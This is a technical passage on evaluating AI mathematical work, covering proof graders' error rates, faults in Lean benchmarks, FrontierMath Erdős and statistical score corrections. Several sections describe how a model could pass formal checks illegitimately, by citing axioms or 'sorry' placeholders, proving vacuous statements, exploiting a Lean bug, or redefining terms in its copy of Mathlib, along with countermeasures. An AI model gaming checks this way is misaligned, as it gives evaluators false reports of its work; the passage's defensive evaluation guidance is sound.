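Weak graders mostly miss errors, so one remedy is to have a grader read each proof several times. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) test rejecting a proof if any reading reports an error.

Suppose that each of three readings catches 60% of wrong proofs and raises false alarms on 5% of correct ones, and that the readings are independent. All three miss a wrong proof with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the rule catches 93.6%. All three accept a correct proof with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so false alarms rise to 14.3%. A majority vote is included for comparison:

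| Rule | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 60% | 5% |
| At least two of three report an error | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| At least one of three reports an error | 93.6% | 14.3% |

For measuring progress, the pessimistic rule is the best of the three. The detection rate minus the false rejection rate gives the fraction of a true gain that appears in measured scores. This fraction rises from 0.55 with one reading to 0.79 with the pessimistic rule, so a true 10-point gain appears as about 8 points instead of 5.5. But if 900 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the rule rejects about 94 wrong proofs and 128 correct ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Anyone who uses it to filter proofs needs to tolerate losing the correct proofs or review the rejected ones.

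Majority voting can even make detection worse. If each reading catches only 30% of errors, a majority of three catches 21.6%, whereas the pessimistic rule catches 65.7%. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that voting changed almost nothing on IMO-GradingBench, and Pandit and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss-20B on Hard2Verify. Letting that model reason longer in a single reading, however, raised its step-level balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

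Huang and colleagues got their best results from a version that reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Obvious mistakes take only one reading to find, and subtle ones get a closer look. On the 1,000 IMO-GradingBench proofs, where only full marks counted as correct, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82%, but false rejections also rose from 8% to 15%.

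That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than independent readings would give. Each step of a long proof appears in three readings, and three independent readings that each caught 66% of errors would together catch 96%. The method doesn't divide short proofs as finely, which explains some of the shortfall. Repeated readings by one model probably also miss some of the same errors, as panels of different judges do.

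### False alarms that were real errors

The researchers then examined cases in which the pessimistic rule had rejected a proof that the expert markers considered correct. They sorted the reported errors by whether they invalidated the proof, were easy to repair, or did not exist:

| Grader | Cases reviewed | Serious error | Minor error | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
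| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms from the three stronger graders, the grader had found a serious error that the original markers missed. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, about half of its 15% false rejection rate comes from mistakes in the expert marks. The minor errors are harder to classify, because two careful markers could disagree about whether a small slip should fail a proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes judgements of written proofs as often subjective.

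The samples are small, and the reviewers had developed the method, so they had a reason to side with the graders. Their verdicts on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that they did not do so automatically. Like the audits of answer keys that examine only rejected answers, the review covered one kind of error. The reviewers looked for wrong proofs that the experts had passed, but not for correct proofs that the experts had failed. Even so, they found enough errors to limit what IMO-GradingBench can measure. Once a grader finds errors that the experts missed, a higher score may only mean that it repeats more of the experts' mistakes.

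### An old grader and a stronger solver

A grader's detection rate can fall when the solver, the model writing the solutions, is stronger. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. This is the result of Zhou and colleagues given earlier as false acceptance rates of 0.32 and 0.83.

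Nearly all the graders in the study showed the same pattern, which also appeared on knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. Their acceptance of correct solutions changed much less, rising slightly with stronger solvers. To test whether strong models make mistakes that are harder to see, Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions. Fewer of the stronger solvers' solutions contained such errors. Natural mistakes by a strong solver therefore differ from a weak solver's in much the same way that natural mistakes differ from planted ones.

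Suppose half of each model's solutions are wrong and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones. Out of 100 solutions from the weaker model, the grader accepts about 48 correct and 16 wrong, so a quarter of the accepted solutions are wrong. Out of 100 from the stronger model, it accepts about 48 correct and 42 wrong, so 47% of the accepted solutions are wrong. An evaluator who had tested the grader only on the weaker model would expect it to catch about two-thirds of the stronger model's wrong solutions, but it catches only about one in six.

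A somewhat better grader may not catch many more of a strong solver's errors. Zhou and colleagues measured how much a grader improved a solver's accuracy by filtering out rejected solutions. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors. The newer graders in Hard2Verify detected far more errors, but they too had their highest detection rates on solutions by the weakest of the three solvers, Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest detection rates on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

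The fall from 68% to 17% was measured for one older grader, working without a key on problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so current systems may differ. But a detection rate depends on both the grader and the solver, so an evaluator who reuses a grader on a new model needs to test it again on that model's mistakes. The risk of relying on an outdated detection rate is greatest when developers train a model against a fixed grader, because the model keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet directly measured how much detection declines during such training.

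## Grading with a proof assistant

Judges of written proofs sometimes miss an error because the argument around it sounds right. A proof assistant avoids this by accepting a proof only if it can check every step by fixed rules. The benchmarks in this section use the proof assistant Lean. Its large library, Mathlib, contains theorems already proved in Lean, along with definitions.

### What the kernel checks

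Grading starts with a formal statement, a translation of the problem into Lean. It declares the objects involved, lists the hypotheses and ends with the goal. For example, if the problem is to prove that *n*² + *n* is always even, the formal statement declares *n* to be an integer and sets the goal that 2 divides *n*² + *n*. To prove this, a model might factor the expression as *n*(*n* + 1) and treat even and odd *n* separately.

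The model writes these steps as tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression". Each tactic runs a program that searches for the detailed inferences behind the step. Lean assembles the inferences into a complete proof, and the kernel, a small program, checks that each one follows from the rules of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid inference, the kernel rejects it, so an evaluator has to trust the kernel but not the tactics or the model.

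If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, given its hypotheses and Lean's axioms. A rejection is much weaker evidence that the argument is wrong, because Lean rejects even a sound argument if the model leaves one routine step unfinished. Incomplete proofs receive no partial credit.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system in which a language model translates each final answer into Lean and another program then searches for a proof. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The rule-based checkers described earlier had a precision of at least 99% on mathematics. So adding a proof assistant can make a grader worse if nobody checks the translations.

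### One missing condition

A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, is about a sequence of whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … For every positive *n*, the terms whose positions divide *n* add up to 2^*n*. For example, *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₆ = 64 when *n* = 6. The task is to prove that *n* always divides *a*ₙ.

The Lean version leaves out the word "positive", so its hypothesis also covers *n* = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, which makes the sum 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1. Any conclusion, true or false, follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is vacuous and a model can prove it in a few lines without any number theory.

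A missing condition can also make a problem impossible. In one competition problem, 997 points lie in a plane and the midpoint of every pair is coloured red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false and no model can prove it.

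A reader who doesn't know Lean's arithmetic can't see some faults. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Another FormalMath problem compares the numbers of the form *a*² + 1 with those of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive. The first set is 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the second contains all of these and 1. The Lean version uses the same formula, but *b* = 1 gives 5 instead of 2, because 1 − 4 is 0. The second set then starts at 5, so the claim that it contains the first is false.

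### The audit of five benchmarks

These examples come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of FormalMath, CombiBench, ProverBench, ProofNet and miniF2F. The researchers wrote programs that search Lean statements for common faults, and ran them on 10,318 statements from 13 versions of the five benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of these, the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample.

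Gupta and Joshi repeat both totals in their October 2026 survey. Most of the findings are only warnings, so the totals do not show that nearly half the statements are faulty. The largest group, 1,518, concerns division by a quantity that the program could not show to be nonzero. A language model that reviewed the warnings for ProverBench dismissed about a third of them. The totals also count some faults more than once, because seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of miniF2F. Half of the 398 proven findings are in ProverBench and involve axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If a benchmark file states a result as an axiom, a model can "prove" the result by citing the axiom.

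Faults push scores in both directions:

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | The sequence problem that includes *n* = 0 | Raises |
| Missing part of the task | An olympiad problem that asks for an inequality and when equality holds, with only the inequality in Lean | Raises |
| Result available as an axiom | The axiom findings in ProverBench | Raises |
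| Success reported without a kernel check | A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 | Raises |
| False statement | The 997 points that may coincide | Lowers |
| Arithmetic that changes the meaning | The two sets of numbers | Lowers in this case |

A bug in Lean affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. A search command left a gap in the proof, and a second error stopped Lean before it issued the usual warning. Lean reported no errors even though the kernel had never checked the theorem.

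To measure the effect of false statements, which are impossible to prove, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In contrast, repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates on ProofNet.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose 100 statements include 10 that are impossible and 10 that any model can prove trivially. A model that can solve half of the other 80 scores 40 + 10 = 50%, as it would on a sound benchmark. But a model that can solve 10% of them scores 18%, and one that can solve 90% scores 82%, so a true difference of 80 points appears as 64. The formula from earlier gives the same results with both error rates set to 10%, even though the kernel has made no mistakes.

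The 398 proven findings greatly understate the number of faults. The programs proved only five faults in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean proofs, a model judge and human review, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found that 104 (28%) were false. Another 100 were not false but didn't match the original problem. The two audits may have used slightly different copies of ProofNet, but that can't explain such a large gap. Because 28% of the statements are false, even a perfect prover could score no more than 72%. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, depending mainly on how carefully people had prepared the benchmarks.

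Correcting a benchmark can change scores by more than a new model does. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems. For systems that had to translate each problem and then prove it, the best accuracy rose from 40% on the original benchmark to 70% on the corrected one.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, is an example of careful formal grading. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. Bloom had criticised using the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because some problems are famous and others are obscure and easy. He chose only problems whose solution would be good enough for a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

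Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) said that the organization's staff were not Lean experts, that errors might remain, and that the organization was seeking further expert review.

A model may either prove or disprove each conjecture. This is fairer than requiring a proof, since nobody knows which conjectures are true, but it changes the effect of a faulty statement. In an ordinary formal benchmark, every model loses a point on a statement that is false because of a missing condition. Here a model could gain a point by disproving it with a trivial case such as *n* = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar accident with another Erdős problem, number 124. Nobody had noticed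 that the Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended until an AI system called Aristotle found an easy proof of it.

A problem may also have several reasonable translations. In an earlier project, an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. According to Epoch AI, these nine results unambiguously settled only four problems. In another problem, the word "density" could mean three things. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the statement is still open under the third.

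Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Counting further attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six tries and the other in all four, so its success was not due to luck on one run.

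The budget affected the score. Erdős's oldest problem on the list, from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. Epoch AI had accidentally allowed the model to spend more than $500 per problem by metering it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. After recalculating the costs, Epoch AI excluded this solution, which would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

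GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures when given larger budgets and repeated attempts. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Neither these attempts nor solutions found by others count towards the score. By the end of October, 17 conjectures had been settled, most of them by others, and Epoch AI credits many of those to a single release by OpenAI.

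### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company put them in a public repository with a procedure for revisions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release four days later. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and its success rate depends on what counts as success:

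| Standard | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

The last row covers the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof, every step of which Lean's kernel has checked. A person has to check the other results by reading the paper.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Readers could not have checked all the papers in a day, so the three withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate.

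The withdrawals are also weak evidence about the value of Lean. If a withdrawn paper had a Lean proof, the error must have been in the formal statement or in a part of the paper the proof didn't cover, assuming the kernel worked properly. If none of the three had one, that could easily be a coincidence, because when 58% of papers lack a Lean proof, three chosen at random will all lack one about 20% of the time.

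The Lean proofs don't show that the formal statements match the original problems, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the match. Confirming it is much easier for some results than for others. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can review it in minutes and leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel. Someone else has also repeated the Lean check.

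Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a referee would have to check three papers. A Lean file that used those two results would have to either prove them or explicitly list them as assumptions.

### Checking a formal benchmark

An evaluator should begin by having someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean read every formal statement, along with any special definitions it uses. A language model can help decide which statements need the most attention. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors for under $7, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so people had to do most of the work of separating real errors from false alarms.

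The next step is to test the statement with an automatic prover. If the prover can prove the statement's negation, the statement is false. If it can derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, the statement is vacuous. These tests can expose a fault, but passing them doesn't show that the statement is faithful. For an open conjecture, a disproof might be a real discovery, so an expert has to read it before anyone changes the statement.

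For problems with a single answer, the evaluator can also check the translation into Lean by trying to prove that a wrong answer is correct. If two different answers are provable, the translation must be faulty. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested this with the correct answer and seven wrong ones for each problem. The method flagged 1.8% of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, as well as 225 statements by weaker translators. Two model judges agreed that 187 of the 225 were unfaithful. Both judged another 17 faithful when they had only read the statements, but changed their verdicts on all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

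The evaluator must then decide which axioms a proof may use. Epoch AI allows only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof, and the command "native_decide", which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Benchmark files often use "sorry" to mark where the proof should go, but this also makes the unproved statement available for a model to cite. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using "proof_wanted" instead, which displays the statement without making it available. They also advise turning off a setting that lets Lean treat a mistyped name as a new variable.

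Finally, the evaluator should check the proof again in a clean environment. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model has full control of the computer it works on and could alter its copy of Mathlib or of the conjecture. Only the text of its proof leaves that computer. Comparator then compiles the proof on a separate computer and runs everything through the kernel from the beginning. It also compares the conjecture and every definition behind it with a trusted copy, so a model that redefined "prime" to make its task easier would fail.

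*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines several of these steps in one procedure that inspects the axioms, searches for forbidden tactics, tries to prove the negation and scores how well the formal statement matches the original. Evaluators should also publish the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and the benchmark they used. Definitions can change between versions, and papers that report miniF2F scores often don't specify which copy they used.

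### Costs and poor fits

Formal grading moves much of the work from the referee to the model. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that was not in the library. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how a model could make a mathematical breakthrough and still use up its budget before formalising it. A low score on FrontierMath Erdős is therefore weaker evidence about a model's mathematical ability than a high score. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, including the cost of writing the Lean proof.

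Lean is best suited to precise claims about objects that Mathlib already defines, so a question that asks for a value has to be rewritten as claims first. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each value. Proving any of them would disprove the other two, so one discovery could earn three of the 68 points, which is more than GPT-6 Astra scored in total.

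Some valuable results earn no credit. Showing that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem would explain why the conjecture is so hard, but the benchmark accepts only a proof or a disproof. The kernel also does not check whether a proof contains a new idea or helps anyone understand the subject.

For problems that are hard to state in Lean, evaluators can ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the freedom to include such problems as one reason its other collection of unsolved problems does not use Lean. But each problem needs its own checking program, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that collection can't be solved in the required form, since the object may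 not exist. Most open problems ask for a general proof and have no such object to test. Evaluators must either formalise these problems or use Epoch AI's other alternative, expert referees, who must start again with every new system.

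## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

Few benchmarks can use a proof assistant, so most scores come from graders that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. An evaluator can estimate how much these errors changed a score by having people regrade a random sample of the answers. The same sample shows how uncertain the corrected score is.

### Drawing and marking the samples

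The evaluator first separates one model's answers into those the grader accepted and those it rejected, then draws a random sample from each group to audit. Sampling the groups separately ensures that the audit covers enough of both. If a grader accepts 95% of answers, a single random sample of 100 would contain only about five rejected ones, too few to estimate what share of all rejected answers are correct.

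The evaluator then shuffles the two samples together and removes the model's name, the grader's verdict and any explanation the grader wrote. A marker who knows that the grader accepted an answer may check it less carefully, which would make the grader seem more accurate than it is.

Two people mark each answer independently. They can consult the answer key but shouldn't assume it is right, because a wrong key would mislead them as it would the grader. If they disagree, they discuss the answer or ask a third expert. The evaluator should keep both people's original marks, since frequent disagreement is a sign that the audit is unreliable.

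Finally, the evaluator repeats the procedure for every model in the comparison, because the grader's error rates may differ between them.

### From the audit to a corrected score

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 problems once each and the grader accepts 620 of the answers. The markers examine 200 accepted answers and find that 170 (85%) are correct. They also examine 100 rejected answers and find that 6 (6%) are correct. Applying these percentages to all the answers gives:

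| | Correct (estimated) | Wrong (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 527 | 93 | 620 |
| Grader rejects | 23 | 357 | 380 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The corrected score is 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.06 = 55.0%, so the reported 62% was about seven points too high.

The table also gives the grader's false acceptance rate, which is 93 of 450, or about 21%, and its false rejection rate, which is 23 of 550, or about 4%.

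Different samples would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error measures how much the corrected score would typically vary from one pair of samples to another:

√(0.62² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.38² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) = √(0.000245 + 0.000081) ≈ 0.018

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the audit alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±3.5 points. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the accepted answers, which are more numerous and contain more errors. The split of 200 accepted and 100 rejected answers was therefore close to the best possible split of 213 and 87.

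Some answers may remain unsettled even after discussion. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, warns against discarding unclear results. One option it gives is to calculate the results twice, counting the unclear cases first one way and then the other. If 10 of the 30 accepted answers that counted as wrong were unsettled, the corrected score would be 55.0% counting those 10 as wrong and 58.1% counting them as correct.

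### Uncertainty from having few problems

The audit estimates how many of these 1,000 answers are correct, but a benchmark score is usually meant to show how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger collection. For a model with accuracy *a* on *n* problems, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With *a* = 0.55 and *n* = 1,000, this gives a 95% confidence interval of ±3.1 points, even if the grading is perfect.

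Combining this directly with the ±3.5 points from the audit would count some of the uncertainty twice. The markers have already settled 300 of the 1,000 answers, so only the other 700 are in doubt, which reduces the audit's part to ±2.9 points. The two parts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives ±4.3 points in total.

On a small benchmark, the number of problems affects the score's uncertainty far more than the audit does. The two AIME papers in a given year have 30 problems in total, so the score of a model that solves half of them has an uncertainty of about ±18 points. Running the model several times reduces this somewhat. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four attempts at each problem halve the variance, but even unlimited attempts remove only two-thirds of it. On 30 such problems, the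 uncertainty would fall from ±18 points to ±13 with four attempts and never below ±10.

Repeated answers to one problem are not independent, so an evaluator can't treat four attempts at 30 problems as 120 problems. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from each problem's average score. Related problems, such as translations of one question, are not independent either. On one reading test, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. An auditor who re-marks several answers to the same problem also needs to treat them as a group.

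Readers should check what published error bars mean. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on its AIME benchmark and 8 times on MATH Level 5, and its main charts show one standard error in each direction, an interval that contains the true average only about 68% of the time. Error bars also usually leave out the grader's mistakes. In the study of open-weight proof checkers mentioned earlier, Gupta and colleagues say that their intervals do not account for systematic grading error.

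*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model judge and the wording of its prompt. In its tests, which concerned safety and political ideology, ignoring this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. An audit avoids much of this problem because the markers check the verdicts that a particular judge gave, but it no longer applies if the evaluator changes the judge or its prompt.

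### Correcting with known error rates

If an evaluator already knows the grader's error rates, there is another way to correct the score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It reverses the earlier formula for the reported score:

estimated accuracy = (*R* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *r*)

With a reported score *R* of 0.62, a false acceptance rate *f* of 0.20 and a false rejection rate *r* of 0.05, the estimate is 0.42/0.75 = 56%. This differs slightly from 55.0% only because the audit's rates are rounded here. With the exact rates, the two methods give the same result.

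Unlike the first model's audit percentages, Rogan and Gladen's formula can work for a model with a different accuracy. Suppose a second model solves 80% of the problems and the grader has the same error rates, about 21% and 4%. The grader will accept about 81% of the answers, and the formula correctly returns 80%. Reusing the first model's audit percentages would give 0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.06, or only 70%, because a better model's accepted answers contain fewer mistakes and more than 85% of them are correct.

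But the formula requires the error rates to be the same for both models, and they often aren't. Suppose an evaluator measured *f* as 0.20 on an older model, but the grader accepts 30% of a new model's wrong answers. If the new model solves half the problems and *r* is 0.05, its reported score will be 62.5% and its corrected score 56.7%, still almost seven points too high. The corrected score can also be wrong if the rates were measured on easy problems and the grader makes more mistakes on hard ones.

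Dividing by 1 − *f* − *r* also magnifies any error in the reported score. An error of one point becomes 1.3 points in the corrected score when the denominator is 0.75, and 20 points when it is 0.05. When the denominator is zero, the grader's verdicts contain no information about accuracy, so the score can't be corrected.

The formula can give impossible results, such as an estimated accuracy of about −7% when *R* is 0.15 and *f* is 0.20. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that a negative estimate means the error rates are incompatible with the observed data, perhaps because those rates came from an unsuitable population. Chance can also produce a slightly negative value when the true accuracy is near zero. An evaluator who replaces the result with 0% should also report the original value, because 0% alone would hide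 the possible problem.

In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty arose because the study that measured those errors included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A grader's false acceptance rate is just as uncertain if it is estimated from a few dozen wrong answers.

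### Reporting scores from model judges

Lee and colleagues adapted Rogan and Gladen's method for model judges in 2025. They recommend reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited numbers of test answers and human marks. In the simulations described earlier, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried.

The number of human-marked examples needed depends on the judge. For a judge with *f* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1 that accepts 30% of a model's answers, about 200 are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, provided the test itself is very large.

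Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the marking between correct and wrong answers. The evaluator marks about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aims for this ratio:

wrong answers / correct answers ≈ (1/*R* − 1) × √(*f*/*r*)

With *R* = 0.62, *f* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.05, the ratio is about 1.2, so 300 marks would cover about 165 wrong answers and 135 correct ones. The evaluator can't know in advance which answers are correct, so this split is easiest to get from a collection of answers that experts have already marked.

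They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A model judge predicted the votes, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to correct its estimates of how often each of six models won. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they would be little use for separating models only a few points apart.

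An evaluator with a fixed number of human marks could also ignore the judge and estimate accuracy from those marks alone. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better. If the judge's two error rates are equal, their correction can beat human marking alone only when both rates are below about 15%, and only over a limited range of true accuracies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

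### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many unreliable judgements with a few trustworthy ones. In grading, the evaluator runs the automatic grader on every answer and has people mark a random sample. The sample shows how far the grader's score is too high or too low on average, and the evaluator subtracts that error from the overall score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this average error the rectifier.

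In the example, suppose that people mark a random sample of 300 answers without first separating the accepted from the rejected. They find 28 wrong answers that the grader accepted and 7 correct ones that it rejected. The grader therefore accepted 21 more answers than it should have, or 7% of the sample. Subtracting 7 percentage points from the reported 62% gives 55%. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate *f* or *r*, or divide by a number that might be close to zero.

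The method remains valid even if the grader is poor, but the estimate can then be less precise than one based on human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the grader's verdicts according to how well they predict the human marks. If the verdicts are useless, their weight falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the human marks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. The most precise of the methods they compare replaces each verdict with the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. The audit in the example does this, using 85% for accepted answers and 6% for rejected ones.

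The table compares four ways of using 300 human marks in the example. The uncertainty includes the limited number of problems:

| Use of the 300 marks | Uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|
| Mark 300 random answers and ignore the grader | ±5.6 points |
| Measure *f* and *r* on a separate set of 150 correct and 150 wrong answers | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with 300 random answers | ±4.4 points |
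| Audit 200 accepted and 100 rejected answers | ±4.3 points |

People would have to mark about 520 answers to match the audit without using the grader. The second method is the least precise here, but only its marks might be reusable for another model.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for using the method. The marked answers must come from the same population as the rest, so an evaluator can't mark only the short or easy ones. The evaluator also can't use the same human marks both to improve the grader and to measure its errors. If someone rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with 300 human marks, its error rate on those answers will be misleadingly low. Song and colleagues demonstrated this problem on housing prices, where reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow.

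### Testing the corrections on real answers

Fiedler tested several corrections on the MMLU-Pro comparison between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 described earlier. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
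| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate marks for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Using the same error rates for both models made the results worse than no correction. In biology, it turned a true lead of about 5 points into an apparent deficit of 33 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the biology interval widened to more than 100 points. For Gemma's biology answers, 1 − *f* − *r* was only about 0.09, so small errors in the rates had a very large effect on the corrected score.

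PPI++ did best overall. Its estimates showed almost no difference between the models in mathematics and put the right model ahead in biology, but greatly overstated the lead. These results support auditing each model separately, but also show that no correction can fully make up for a very poor judge.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates and 1 − *f* − *r* for each model, with confidence intervals. A clear difference between models is a reason not to correct all their scores with the same error rates. But a shared correction can fail even without a clear difference, as it did in mathematics, where the measured difference in 1 − *f* − *r* could have been due to chance.

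### How many answers to re-mark

Halving the audit's uncertainty takes about four times as many marks. In the example, reducing it from ±3.5 points to ±1.75 would, by the simple formula, take 800 accepted answers and 400 rejected ones, more than there are of either. With a grader this inaccurate, an evaluator who needs that much precision would do better to have people mark most of the answers or to find a better grader. If 99% of the grader's accepted answers were correct and 99% of its rejected answers were wrong, the original 300 marks would leave an uncertainty of only about ±1.1 points.

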